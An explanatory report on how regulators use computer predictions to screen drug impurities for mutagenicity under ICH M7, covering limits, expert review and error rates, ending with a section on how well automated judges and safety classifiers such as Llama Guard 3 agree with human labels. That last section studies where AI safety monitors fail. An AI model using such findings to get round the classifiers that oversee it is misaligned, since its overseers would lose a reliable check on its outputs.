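The general limit on a mutagenic impurity in a lifelong treatment is 1.5 micrograms a day, which toxicologists call the threshold of toxicological concern. At that dose, the theoretical extra lifetime risk of cancer is less than 1 in 100,000, compared with an ordinary lifetime risk of more than 1 in 3.

The calculation behind such limits starts with the daily dose that gives tumours to half of the animals in a study. Toxicologists assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, so a dose 50,000 times smaller would cause tumours in 1 animal in 100,000. For ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen, the starting dose in rats is 21.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 50,000 and multiplying by a human weight of 50 kilograms gives a limit of 21.3 micrograms a day.

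Most impurities have no such animal data, so regulators needed a general limit. Honma traces it to an FDA policy on chemicals that migrate into food from packaging. Researchers used data on more than 1,000 chemicals and assumed that about a tenth of all chemicals cause cancer. They estimated that an intake of 1.5 micrograms a day would keep the cancer risk below 1 in 100,000 for 99% of chemicals. Some groups, including the nitrosamines, are so potent that they need much lower limits.

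Shorter treatments have higher daily limits because the calculation assumes that risk depends on the total dose. A patient may receive 10 micrograms a day for up to 10 years, 20 for up to a year, or 120 for less than a month. If a drug substance has three or more specified impurities in Classes 2 and 3, their total must also stay within a limit, set at 5 micrograms a day for lifelong treatment. According to the guideline, the whole concept is "highly hypothetical" and the real increase in cancer is likely to be much smaller than the calculated one.

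This limit applies only to impurities that the company treats as mutagens, so it doesn't protect patients from a mutagen that both models have wrongly passed. Two negative predictions can replace the laboratory test for an impurity taken at up to 1 milligram a day, about 670 times the general limit. By the same proportional calculation, taking that much for life would carry a cancer risk of about 1 in 150 if the impurity were as potent as the general limit assumes. This is an extreme case, because most carcinogens are weaker and many impurities are present in far smaller amounts. But the low risk figure for the 1.5-microgram limit can't be used to estimate the harm from false negatives.

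### How the FDA checks a prediction

The FDA had years of experience with these models before it accepted companies' predictions in place of tests. Its drug centre began research on them in the late 1990s, according to Kruhlak. Staff built databases, obtained software through agreements with developers, and used the predictions as background for their decisions. In 2007 the centre considered using the models to assess impurities, and in 2008 it issued draft guidance, six years before ICH M7.

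Companies now usually run the predictions, and FDA reviewers check the submissions. According to Amberg and colleagues, who include FDA scientists, a reviewer examines the software, results, conclusion and any expert review, but doesn't rerun the models. A reviewer with concerns can send the case to the FDA's Computational Toxicology Consultation Service, whose staff may run the predictions again.

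Several problems can prompt a referral. The company may have documented its work poorly, relied on only one method, or used unfamiliar software or a model that doesn't follow the OECD principles. Its conclusion may contradict the predictions without explanation. The company may also have used an old version of the software when a newer one would probably give a different answer.

In 2016, the service received 217 requests about ICH M7 submissions, covering 473 chemicals. About 90% concerned generic drugs. These figures cover only the cases that reviewers referred, so they don't measure the share of all predictions that the FDA checked independently. The service also works beyond ICH M7. It supports hundreds of drug applications and other reviews each year, according to *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues* (Chiu, Racz and colleagues, 2023).

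In a full check, as Kruhlak described it in 2014, FDA staff first compare the submitted structure with the chemical's formula and molecular weight to confirm that they have the right molecule. They search for test results on the impurity and similar chemicals, then run programs from three different developers. Finally, they examine which part of the molecule produced each alert, which training examples support it, and whether the impurity falls within each model's domain. The FDA chose software that is also available to companies, so each side can reproduce the other's results, and the FDA can do so without a sample of the impurity.

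### Revisions since 2014

Since 2014, the central rule has been that two negative predictions, one from each kind of method, are sufficient. The first revision, in March 2017, added an appendix with individual limits for 14 chemicals common in drug manufacturing.

Meanwhile, regulators in different countries were interpreting parts of the guideline differently. To make practice more consistent, ICH drafted the questions-and-answers document in June 2020 and approved it on 24 May 2022, according to the history in the European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023). The document clarified, among other things, that a company can't count an out-of-domain result as a negative prediction.

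The second revision, in April 2023, added limits for seven more chemicals. It also moved HIV drugs into the category for lifelong treatment, because patients now take them for longer. This lowered the general limit on a mutagenic impurity in new HIV drugs from 10 to 1.5 micrograms a day.

ICH is now preparing a third revision to harmonise the limits on nitrosamines. A work plan from October 2024, which USP's *ICH M7 & Nitrosamines Impurities* reproduces, schedules a draft for public comment in May 2027 and adoption in May 2028.

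## What happens when the two predictions disagree or one gives no answer?

An impurity passes under ICH M7 if both predictions are clearly negative, but companies often don't get that result. Amberg and colleagues collected predictions for 15,886 chemicals that drug companies had already put through the Ames test. Both methods gave a clear positive or negative for 63.5% of the chemicals, and the two predictions conflicted for about one in 12 of these. For the other 36.5%, at least one method gave no clear answer.

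A method can fail to give a clear answer in two ways. An indeterminate result means the model has data on similar chemicals, but the evidence falls between positive and negative. An out-of-domain result means the impurity is too different from the chemicals used to build the model, often because it contains a fragment that none of them has. The table gives the usual action for each combination of results, regardless of which method produced which.

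| Results from the two methods | Usual action |
|---|---|
| Both negative | Class 5, sometimes after an expert's quick look for missed alerts |
| Both positive | Class 3, unless there is very strong evidence against both predictions |
| One positive, one negative | Class 3, unless expert review shows that the alert doesn't apply |
| One positive, one indeterminate or out-of-domain | Class 3, unless expert review refutes the alert and also resolves the other result |
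| One negative, one indeterminate | Expert review of what caused the indeterminate result, then Class 5 if the evidence supports it and Class 3 if not |
| One negative, one out-of-domain | Expert review using similar chemicals, chemical reactivity or another model, then Class 5 or Class 3 |
| Neither positive nor negative from either method | Expert review, usually with evidence from outside both models, then Class 5 or Class 3 |

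A Class 3 impurity must either be kept below a strict limit or be given an Ames test. The claim that overturning two positive predictions takes strong evidence comes from *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023), training material from Lhasa Limited, which makes both a rule-based and a statistical prediction program. The slides describe expert review as essential for every impurity, which goes further than the ICH M7 guideline.

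### Why "no answer" is neither a pass nor a fail

An out-of-domain result can't count as a negative. If a chemical fragment was absent from a statistical program's training data, the program can't have learned whether the fragment causes mutations, so the lack of an alert isn't reassuring. The FDA questions and answers still describe an out-of-domain impurity as unlikely to be a mutagen, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA.

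*The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) describes a compound in which a nitrogen atom is bonded to a fluorine atom and two sulfonyl groups. The rule-based program found no alert but warned that it had no reference chemicals with this arrangement, and the statistical program classed the compound as out-of-domain for the same reason. The reviewers found no test data on similar chemicals, but they knew that the compound readily transfers its fluorine to other molecules. They suspected that it might also react with DNA, so they assigned it to Class 3. Its Ames test was positive.

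The opposite policy, treating every missing answer as a positive, would be safer but would remove much of the benefit of using predictions. In the set that Amberg and colleagues analysed, 4,738 chemicals (30%) had no positive prediction but also lacked two clear negatives. Companies would have to test or control every such impurity, although about 86% of these chemicals were not mutagens. Amberg and colleagues, many of whom work for drug companies, argue that this would add unnecessary costs and delay new medicines.

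Companies have mostly relied on expert judgment instead. Among drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, 18% of the impurities had an out-of-domain result. Companies resolved 70% of these cases with expert knowledge and 6% with an additional model. They tested or controlled the impurity in 21% of cases and did nothing further in 3%. Expert knowledge therefore settled about one in eight of all the impurities. Doing nothing further would not satisfy the questions and answers that ICH approved in 2022.

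### Grounds for overruling a prediction

An expert may overrule any prediction, including a negative one. Under the guideline, the expert should give a rationale, but Honma noted in 2020 that the guideline sets out no particular strategy for reaching one.

The most direct evidence is an Ames result for a structurally similar chemical, called an analogue. Amberg and colleagues describe an impurity that differed from its drug only by an extra hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom), which is not reactive. The statistical program had classed both as out-of-domain for the same reason. Because the drug had tested negative, the reviewers put the impurity in Class 5. Experts can also disregard a mutagenic analogue if it has another chemical group that is more likely to have caused the mutations.

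Reviewers can use chemical mechanism to judge whether an alert applies. In the study by Foster and colleagues, the rule-based program gave a positive prediction for one aromatic amide, while the statistical program gave a negative one. Such an amide can damage DNA only after the body converts it into an amine. Two close relatives of the amine that this compound would form had already tested negative, so the reviewers overruled the alert. The compound's own Ames test was also negative.

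Knowing how an impurity reacts doesn't always lead to a single classification. Amberg and colleagues describe an impurity that reacts with water to form hydrazoic acid, which shows evidence of mutagenicity. They call Class 3 the conservative choice, but they also accept Class 5 with a suitable justification, because sodium azide, a salt of that acid, didn't cause cancer in a two-year animal study.

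Experts can also look for faults in the training examples behind a prediction. A statistical program may link a fragment with mutations because the training chemicals that contain it also have another, mutagenic part. Foster and colleagues reviewed another compound that the statistical program had predicted to be positive with only 7% confidence. The mutagens among the training examples behind that prediction had amine or nitro groups that the compound lacked, and the most similar example had tested negative in five bacterial strains. The reviewers concluded that the compound was not mutagenic, and the Ames test was negative.

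The same kind of check can lead reviewers to reject a negative prediction. For a third compound, the statistical program predicted a negative result with 58% confidence, but none of its training examples contained the chemical group that had triggered the rule-based alert. That group can release formaldehyde, which reacts with DNA. The reviewers kept the alert and assigned the compound to Class 3, and the Ames test was positive.

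Finally, a company can run a third model. In its questions and answers, the FDA accepts this if the model is validated, is of the same kind as the one that gave no answer, and covers the impurity in its domain. Companies can also add their own test results to an existing model to widen its domain, though they may have to document the changes and show that the model still follows the OECD principles. Programs define their domains differently, so a company could in principle keep trying programs until one returned a negative. A regulator could notice this only if the company reported every result.

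The written record is therefore an important part of the review. The summary for each impurity should list out-of-domain results as well as positives and negatives, and the full prediction reports go with the safety studies in the marketing application. To justify an override convincingly, the expert needs to identify the part of the molecule behind the prediction, explain why it is or isn't a concern, and give the test data for each analogue. If an impurity has two alerts, the expert has to address both. The FDA specialists who examined Class 4 arguments stress that a negative result for the drug can be grounds for dismissing an alert it shares with the impurity, but the impurity belongs in Class 3 if the other alert still stands.

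### Impurities F and G

Two cases from Amberg and colleagues ended differently, although in both the rule-based program found no alert and the statistical program returned an out-of-domain result.

For Impurity F, the rule-based program also flagged a feature that the molecule shared with a known mutagen. The reviewers ran a second statistical program, which gave an indeterminate result and highlighted the oxime group (a carbon atom double-bonded to a nitrogen atom that carries a hydroxyl group) as potentially reactive. They found that, of the chemicals behind this result, those most similar to Impurity F were mutagens. They also searched other databases and found two more analogues with an oxime group, both of which had tested positive. The reviewers assigned Impurity F to Class 3, even though none of the three programs had returned a positive result.

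For Impurity G, the rule-based program reported a fragment that none of its reference chemicals contained. A second statistical program predicted a negative result. The drug itself, which has a related structure, was negative and in-domain in all three programs and had tested negative in the laboratory. The reviewers found another analogue with a fragment similar to the unfamiliar one, and it was negative in the bacterial strain TA100. Based on all this evidence, they assigned Impurity G to Class 5.

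The evidence for clearing Impurity G is weaker than the number of negative results suggests. The first two programs placed the drug within their domains, so the drug probably lacks the fragment that made the impurity unfamiliar. If so, the drug's negative results are weak evidence about that fragment. The most relevant evidence is the second statistical program's prediction and the analogue's result. Amberg and colleagues give the analogue's result for only one strain, while a full Ames test uses five. They report no Ames test of Impurity F or Impurity G, so the paper doesn't show whether either decision was right.

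### How often experts change the result

Between May 2016 and April 2017, FDA specialists assessed 519 impurities using software from three developers, then reviewed the predictions. Amberg and colleagues report that the expert's conclusion matched the consensus of the programs 87% of the time. Experts changed 2.1% of the negative predictions to positive and 4.2% of the positive ones to negative. Of the indeterminate predictions, they changed 61% to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% as indeterminate.

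If the unchanged predictions count as matches, these percentages imply that about one consensus prediction in seven was indeterminate, and that this group would account for about four-fifths of the changes made by expert review. Expert review therefore made a difference mainly where the programs gave no clear answer.

Amberg and colleagues conclude that most indeterminate predictions are not meaningful signals and that experts can readily downgrade them to negative. But the 87% figure only measures how often experts left a prediction unchanged. The experts could see the predictions, so their agreement was not an independent check, and the paper gives no Ames results for the impurities they cleared.

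In a later FDA study of 1,002 impurities, experts overturned more of the default predictions, 26% in all, according to Lhasa Limited's *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*. They downgraded 24% of the positives, almost six times the share in 2016–2017. They also upgraded 4.6% of the negatives and resolved 91% of the indeterminate results. Their most common reasons were that the alert sat in a different chemical environment in the training examples or that those examples contained other, irrelevant alerts. Experts may have downgraded more positives because the two studies combined the programs' results differently, since a default that counts any single alert as positive gives experts more weak positives to dismiss.

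Two small studies compared expert review with known Ames results. The organisers of a 2019 workshop in Japan chose 20 compounds that they expected would be hard for the programs to classify. Foster and colleagues, who work for Lhasa Limited, scored their own review on 17 of them, including 8 mutagens.

| | Programs combined | After expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagens caught | 3 | 5 |
| Mutagens passed as safe | 3 | 2 |
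| Harmless compounds cleared | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless compounds flagged | 6 | 3 |
| No clear answer | 3 | 1 |

The number of correct answers rose from 5 to 11, but two mutagens still passed the review. Foster and colleagues advise caution because the sample was so small. The organisers had also chosen it for its difficulty.

The other study was a harder test of whether review catches dangerous chemicals. In *A practice of expert review by read-across using QSAR Toolbox*, Fukuchi, Kitazawa and colleagues (2019) reviewed 36 strong mutagens for which the two predictions either conflicted or were both negative. They looked for mutagenic analogues of each chemical and were deliberately cautious. They concluded that 23 were positive and missed the other 13. Because every chemical in the set was a mutagen, the study doesn't measure how many harmless chemicals the same approach would have flagged.

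Eleven of the 36 had two negative predictions, so under the basic rule they could have passed without review, but nine of them had mutagenic analogues. This supports Lhasa Limited's view that experts should look at every impurity, although searching for analogues takes much longer than the quick visual check that Amberg and colleagues suggest for two clear negatives.

### Do experts agree with one another?

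If two qualified reviewers would reach different conclusions about the same impurity, its class depends partly on whom the company asks. More than a hundred experts, mainly from drug companies and regulatory agencies, met in Tokyo in 2016 because there was no consensus on how to conduct these reviews. A survey presented there found that companies had difficulty overturning a positive prediction. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop* (Mishima, Hashizume and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this was probably because experts hadn't agreed on the standard arguments for overturning one.

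One case at the workshop concerned an aromatic amine that the rule-based program had passed and the statistical program had flagged. The presenter judged it negative because all the analogues he had found in a database were negative and a bulky trifluoromethyl group next to the nitrogen should have made it harmless. Others pointed out that the same group can promote mutagenicity when it sits elsewhere on the ring. The meeting report concludes that the evidence was insufficient and that it would be difficult to call the compound negative without an Ames test.

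The participants did agree on several things to check, such as whether the training chemicals behind a positive prediction contain other alerts. They did not settle how similar an analogue has to be or when an argument from chemical reactivity is acceptable. Both questions are central to many overrides, including the clearance of Impurity G.

By the 2019 workshop, researchers had published several frameworks for expert review, and Foster and colleagues found that these shared principles. They still acknowledged that experts looking at the same data might assign a compound to different classes. They expected this especially with carboxylic acid halides, whose Ames results can depend on the solvent the laboratory uses. Three of the 20 workshop compounds were in this group, and the team left all three unclassified. Their paper gives only the team's own answers, so it doesn't measure agreement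 between experts.

The closest thing to a measurement is a European exercise that wasn't about drug impurities. *Results of a round-robin exercise on read-across* (Benfenati, Belli and colleagues, 2016) describes the exercise, which had 40 participants from universities, consultancies, industry and regulatory agencies. In the mutagenicity part, participants submitted 93 assessments of nine chemicals with unpublished Ames results, using any software and analogues they liked. All or most of them gave the same answer on seven of the chemicals, but they were split on the other two. One of those two received six answers of mutagenic, four of non-mutagenic and two of "not sure".

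Agreement depended heavily on the software. Participants who used only ToxRead, a program that shows all the main evidence for and against in one picture, agreed on every chemical that more than one of them assessed. Those who used only the OECD QSAR Toolbox disagreed on seven chemicals out of eight. Toolbox users have to choose how to search for analogues, and these participants had based their answers on different sets of analogues. A fixed procedure also seems to help in a related task, sorting chemicals into the hazard classes of the Cramer scheme. In *Evaluating the consistency of judgments*, groups of experts who had applied the scheme's written rules agreed at least 97% of the time.

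But the participants in the European exercise often agreed on the wrong answer. When the organisers received the Ames results, only one of the nine chemicals turned out to be a mutagen. About 42% of the definite answers were wrong, all false positives. On three of the chemicals, 25 of the 32 answers were "mutagenic", and all 25 were wrong. Nearly half of the assessments came from people who described themselves as unfamiliar with the method, but self-declared experts also got 6 out of 16 wrong. Regulators were the most cautious group, answering "not sure" in 7 of their 20 assessments.

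## How often are the toxicology predictions wrong?

When both methods predict that a chemical is harmless, they are wrong about 8% of the time. The same data imply that the two methods together miss about two in five mutagens. Both figures are for predictions before expert review, across the 15,886 company chemicals that Amberg and colleagues analysed.

### Mutagens that both methods passed

Each company ran the prediction programs on its own compounds and reported the predictions alongside the Ames results, without revealing any structures. The compounds included small molecules used in drug manufacturing and others that resemble finished drugs. Most were probably new to the software, because developers usually build regulatory models from public data. About 17% of all the compounds were mutagens.

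Both methods gave a clear positive or negative result for 10,083 of the chemicals. The counts and percentages in the four rows below are as published. The numbers of mutagens and the totals are calculated from them.

| Rule-based method | Statistical method | Chemicals | Share that were mutagens | Number of mutagens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% | 748 |
| Positive | Negative | 499 | 37.5% | 187 |
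| Negative | Positive | 353 | 24.7% | 87 |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% | 646 |
| Total | | 10,083 | 16.5% | 1,668 |

The rule-based method missed 733 of the 1,668 mutagens (44%), and the statistical method missed 833 (50%). Both methods missed 646 of the same mutagens (39%). If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 370 (22%). In Kruhlak's earlier tests at the FDA, the programs also shared more misses than independent errors would produce, although each program missed far fewer mutagens.

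The statistical method adds less protection than its own sensitivity suggests. Using it alongside the rule-based method caught 87 mutagens that the rule-based method had missed, which raised sensitivity from 56% to 61%, but it also flagged another 266 harmless chemicals.

Companies and regulators often quote the negative predictive value instead, which is 92% here because 7,332 of the 7,978 chemicals with two negative predictions were harmless. But 83.5% of all chemicals in the table were harmless, so a program that called every chemical harmless would have a negative predictive value of 83.5%. Two negative predictions roughly halve the chance that a chemical is a mutagen, from 16.5% to 8.1%.

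Amberg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They couldn't see the structures, so they couldn't rule out duplicates. They had to convert different programs' outputs to a common scale, and the share of mutagens varied between companies. Companies have also generally tested impurities only if a prediction flagged them. This probably makes joint misses look rarer than they are, since a mutagen that the software missed was less likely to get an Ames test and enter the data.

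### Mutagens among the unclear results

The statistical method was out-of-domain for about a quarter of the chemicals. How many of these were mutagens depended on the rule-based result.

| Rule-based result when the statistical method was out-of-domain | Chemicals | Share that were mutagens |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 296 | 36.2% |
| Indeterminate | 78 | 28.2% |
| Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
| Out-of-domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |

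Even among chemicals outside the domain of both methods, the share of mutagens was below the 17% in the whole collection. Amberg and colleagues suggest that many of these chemicals were related to new drugs and lacked reactive groups.

Some statistical programs still calculate a probability for an out-of-domain chemical. When that probability was below 0.2 and the rule-based method was negative, 8.8% of 1,415 chemicals were mutagens. Amberg and colleagues point out that this is close to the rate for two clear negatives, and suggest that a quick visual check by an expert may be enough. But two clear negatives are a lenient standard, since chemicals with that result included 39% of the mutagens in the first table.

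Indeterminate results deserve more caution than Amberg and colleagues' conclusions suggest. Of the 668 chemicals with a negative rule-based result and an indeterminate statistical one, 23.2% were mutagens, almost the same as the 24.7% among chemicals that only the statistical method clearly flagged. Amberg and colleagues hold that most indeterminate results can readily be downgraded, and most of these chemicals were indeed not mutagens, but neither were most of those that only the statistical method flagged.

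By the same calculation, expert review had about 656 mutagens to identify among the 4,738 chemicals that had no positive prediction but also lacked two clear negatives. If companies had passed all of these chemicals without review, they would have doubled the number of mutagens passed.

### What expert review adds

Industry surveys suggest that expert review makes a negative conclusion more reliable. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* (2013), a white paper written while regulators were drafting ICH M7, compared two surveys of American and European drug companies. Most companies relied mainly on a rule-based program, and in every company at least 78% of its negative predictions were correct (the negative predictive value). Adding an expert review, a second program or both often raised this above 90%. Amberg and colleagues cite an earlier survey in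 which the figure was 94% before review.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the share of mutagens in each company's collection. If 22% of a company's chemicals were mutagens, it could reach 78% by passing every chemical. The surveys support using expert review, but they don't show what share of mutagens the experts caught.

The FDA's experience suggests that expert review would miss many of the mutagens that both predictions missed. Its experts changed only 2.1% of negative predictions to positive in one study and 4.6% in another. At those rates, reviewers of the 7,978 chemicals with two negatives would have changed between about 170 and 370 predictions. Even if every change had been correct, at least 280 of the 646 mutagens would still have passed.

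### The Ames/QSAR International Challenge

Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences has tested the prediction programs in two international projects. Japanese law requires companies to submit Ames results for new chemicals they make or import in quantities above 100 kilograms a year. Most of these results are confidential, so developers can't have used them to build their models. *Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity* (Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2018) describes the first project, in which 12 developers tested 17 programs on 12,140 chemicals between 2014 and 2017.

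The institute sent out the structures in three rounds. It released the laboratory results only after the developers had submitted their predictions, and the developers could then use those results to improve their programs before the next round.

The second project, from 2020 to 2022, involved 21 teams and 1,589 new chemicals. The teams could train their models on the chemicals from the first project, and this time the institute also supplied details such as the result for each bacterial strain. Several teams used deep learning. *Evaluation of QSAR models for predicting mutagenicity*, by Furuhama, Kitazawa and colleagues, reports that overall performance was no better than in the first project.

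The table gives averages across programs. The average accuracy for the second project and all the figures in the last row are calculated from the published data.

| | First project, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Second project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagens caught | 56.7% | 58.0% | 57.1% | 46.3% |
| Harmless chemicals cleared | 77.7% | 84.2% | 79.9% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 80.3% | 76.7% | 81.4% |
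| Accuracy if a program passed everything | 85.5% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.1% |

Honma and colleagues conclude that the first project considerably improved all the programs. Most of the average gain came in the second round, from fewer false positives, and sensitivity hardly changed. The third round included more large and unusual molecules, which may have hidden some of the progress. Sensitivity was lower in the second project, but many of the teams were newcomers, and those that had taken part in both projects caught more mutagens. The lower sensitivity therefore doesn't show that the established products got worse.

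The programs did better on strong mutagens, which Japanese regulators define as those that produce more than 1,000 extra bacterial colonies per milligram. In the second project, they caught 62% of these on average. But in the first project, all 17 programs missed the same 18 of the 672 strong mutagens, and only one program caught another 26.

Unfamiliar chemistry seems to be the main difficulty. Honma and colleagues describe a study at the drug company Roche in which four programs caught 65% to 85% of the mutagens in public data, but only 17% to 43% of those among Roche's own compounds. Their more plausible explanation is that new drugs have unusual structures. They also suggest that the small share of mutagens in the company's data was partly responsible, but a small share can't by itself lower the percentage caught, which is calculated only from the mutagens.

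Results can be much better for other groups of chemicals. *Development of a new quantitative structure–activity relationship model for predicting Ames mutagenicity* reports that two established commercial programs each caught 31 of the 44 mutagens (70%) among 406 food flavourings. A regulator therefore needs to know what share of mutagens a program catches among chemicals like those being assessed.

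### From "below 50%" to "about 85%"

Honma wrote in 2025 that the programs' sensitivity for novel chemicals was below 50% when regulators adopted ICH M7 in 2014, and that the average accuracy of many programs has since risen to about 85%. These figures can't be compared directly, because sensitivity is the share of mutagens that the programs detect, and accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct.

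*Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures* (Uesawa, 2024) points out that a program that predicted "harmless" every time would have been 85.5% accurate in the first project and would have looked better than many of the real programs.

In the second project, two models tied for the highest accuracy, at 86.8%, but one caught 32% of the mutagens and the other 39%. The model that caught the most mutagens, 77%, had an accuracy of only 79.5%, so a company choosing software by accuracy would have rejected it.

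That model also gave no clear answer for 19% of the chemicals, and its score covers only the rest. Uesawa analysed 109 sets of predictions from the two projects and found that models that gave predictions for fewer chemicals tended to score higher. The relationship was modest, but it means a published sensitivity can look better because the model skipped some chemicals. One model in the second project gave predictions for just 36% of the chemicals and identified 96% of the strong mutagens among them. When its developers counted its predictions for every chemical, the figure was 76%.

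Developers have much more training data than they did in 2014, and the best programs in the second project did far better than 50%. But the average sensitivity in the two projects does not suggest a rise to anywhere near 85%.

### How far the Ames test agrees with itself

Some apparent prediction errors may be errors in the laboratory results used to check them. Honma argued in 2020 that prediction accuracy of around 80% was close to the achievable maximum, because different laboratories agree on an Ames test result only about 85% of the time.

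The Ames test is still more repeatable than similar tests. Raitano, Pronk and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and uncertainty of data from genotoxicity test guidelines*, examined a European database of pesticide studies and found 78 compounds with at least three acceptable Ames studies. For 22% of these compounds, the studies gave the same result no more than 85% of the time. For four other tests of genetic damage, that share ranged from 56% to 77%, though each had far fewer compounds. In all five tests, inconsistent results were more common among compounds with mostly positive or ambiguous results.

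Wrong labels could account for some of the joint misses in Amberg and colleagues' data. Suppose, for illustration, that the Ames test wrongly labels 3% of harmless chemicals as mutagens. About 230 of the 646 chemicals labeled as mutagens that both methods missed would then be harmless, and the software would have judged them correctly. These wrong labels would also make the two methods' errors look more closely linked than they are, because both methods are marked wrong for the same bad label. The 39% is therefore an estimate of how often both methods disagree with a positive Ames test, which may be higher than the share of true mutagens they both miss.

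Even with an accuracy close to 85%, the programs seem to miss more positives than a second Ames test would. The 85% agreement between laboratories comes from data collected by the US National Toxicology Program, in whose database 35% of chemicals tested positive. If the same was true of the chemicals behind the 85% figure, and half the disagreements were over chemicals the first laboratory found positive, a second laboratory would have confirmed about 79% of the first one's positives. The average program in the challenge projects caught 46% to 58% of the positives, but the comparison is rough because the chemicals were different.

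### When an update changes the answer

A prediction can also change when the developer releases a new version of the software. Hasselgren and colleagues compared versions released between 2014 and 2018 and found that an average of 2% of the 3,367 chemicals went from a joint negative to a positive. Only about half of the chemicals had a joint negative at first, so roughly one in 25 of those negatives became a positive. More chemicals, 3.8% of the total, went from positive to negative.

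New laboratory data cause some of these changes. Chemists didn't know that aryl boronic acids, a group of compounds used in drug manufacturing, could be mutagenic until researchers published Ames results for them. Lhasa Limited then added an alert for them to its rule-based program in 2013, which became one of the main reasons the program's predictions changed from negative to positive. Before the Ames results were published, an expert reviewer would probably have missed the danger too.

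Developers may also reinterpret old data. Certain acid halides react with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common laboratory solvent, and form a substance that can produce a positive Ames result. Most of the acid halides researchers studied tested negative in a solvent that doesn't react with them. A program trained on the earlier results could have predicted the Ames result correctly but been wrong about whether the chemical itself causes mutations.

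Changes to the method can also change predictions. In 2016, Lhasa Limited's statistical program began recording more about the atoms around each fragment. This let it distinguish fragments it had previously treated as the same, and some positive predictions became negative.

The FDA generally treats a prediction as current for two years. Its computational toxicology group keeps a database of impurities it has assessed, so reviewers can reuse a recent conclusion when the same chemical appears in another application. Once the agency has accepted a prediction, it doesn't normally ask for an update later in development, so nobody may notice when a new version of the software would flag an impurity that an older one didn't. ICH M7 doesn't generally apply to drugs already on the market, so a new alert wouldn't by itself require companies to reassess every approved product.

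### Nitrosamines and the question of dose

Even a correct prediction can leave patients at risk if the limit that follows from it is too high. The general limit of 1.5 micrograms a day is too high for nitrosamines, which belong to the "cohort of concern", a few groups of unusually potent carcinogens.

Suppose a nitrosamine is 50 times as potent as the general limit assumes. A patient who took 1.5 micrograms a day for life would have an extra cancer risk of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, by the guideline's proportional calculation. The company would have to reduce the limit to 0.03 micrograms a day to restore the intended risk. A program that predicts only "mutagenic" or "not mutagenic" would give the same answer for this chemical as for a much weaker one.

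An Ames test wouldn't solve the problem. Honma and colleagues point out that about 87% of Ames mutagens cause cancer in rats or mice, but the number of bacterial colonies is a poor guide to how potent a carcinogen is. For instance, some simple alkyl halides are strong mutagens in bacteria but weak carcinogens in rodents.

Regulators already use a chemical's structure to relax some limits. Honma explains that animal cancer studies of monoalkyl chlorides typically support limits more than 30 times the general one, so companies can justify 15 micrograms a day for a member of this group. Nitrosamines need stricter limits. After recent contamination, the planned third revision of ICH M7 will account for each nitrosamine's likely potency, based on its structure. Companies will then need to estimate a safe dose for patients, but neither of the two methods the guideline now requires was designed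 to do that.

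## How accurate are automated judges of AI outputs?

An automated judge can match human graders closely on one set of outputs and do no better than chance on another. In two studies, researchers compared Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 with human labels on the outputs of models under attack. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the classifier scored about 0.79 in one study and about zero in the other, so either figure alone would mislead a regulator.

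### Checking a judge against human labels

To validate a judge, researchers run it on outputs that people have also labelled, and calculate its sensitivity and precision. If several people label an output, the majority view can serve as the reference label.

Developers often quote plain agreement instead, which was 96.8% for the shopping site's invented judge even though it missed most of the fake reviews. Cohen's kappa, the version of the statistic for two graders, corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

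kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The shopping site's judge flags 2.4% of outputs and the graders flag 2%. If both flagged outputs at random at those rates, they would still agree on 95.7% of them, because nearly everything passes. They actually agree on 96.8%, so the judge's kappa is (0.968 − 0.957) / (1 − 0.957), or about 0.26.

The strongest general models show the same gap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, where experts had picked the better of two chatbot answers, 85% agreement with the experts corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Picking the better answer is a different task from spotting harm, so these figures are weak evidence about accuracy on safety tests. Two other results are reasons for caution about validating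 judges in general. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, so its good result on one test didn't carry over to the other. Two judges also gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun but noticeably favoured the answer in a particular position, a bias that a developer checking only for repeatability would have missed.

### How often people disagree

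Human labels are sometimes about as reproducible as Ames test results, but can be much less so. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, annotators agreed on 85.8% of 1,440 responses (kappa 0.71), close to the 85% agreement between laboratories running the Ames test. *DisaBench* (2026) covers harms to disabled people, which are harder to define. Its graders disputed 27.2% of 525 responses, and their kappa averaged 0.31. They agreed least about responses that might express pity, and most about physical harm and stereotyping.

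Borderline cases are the hardest to judge. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts that a strong safety classifier had apparently got wrong, and 27.5% of the labels changed from safe to harmful or the reverse. The study covered prompts, but the same could happen with outputs.

Graders also differ in how strict they are. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people graded the same set of responses, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.6% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.66. The LLM judge, a Gemini model, marked 163 and agreed more closely with the first person than the second person did, with a kappa of 0.83. It must have disagreed with the second person on at least 60 responses. A developer could therefore make this judge look more or less accurate by choosing whose labels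 to compare it with.

It would therefore be unfair to expect an automated judge to agree with people perfectly. RAND, an American research organisation, found that its best single grading model matched or outperformed a small pilot group of non-experts, for a tiny fraction of the time and money. Errors still ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points across its tests. Non-experts are also a weak standard of comparison in fields like chemistry, where Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their own graders knew enough.

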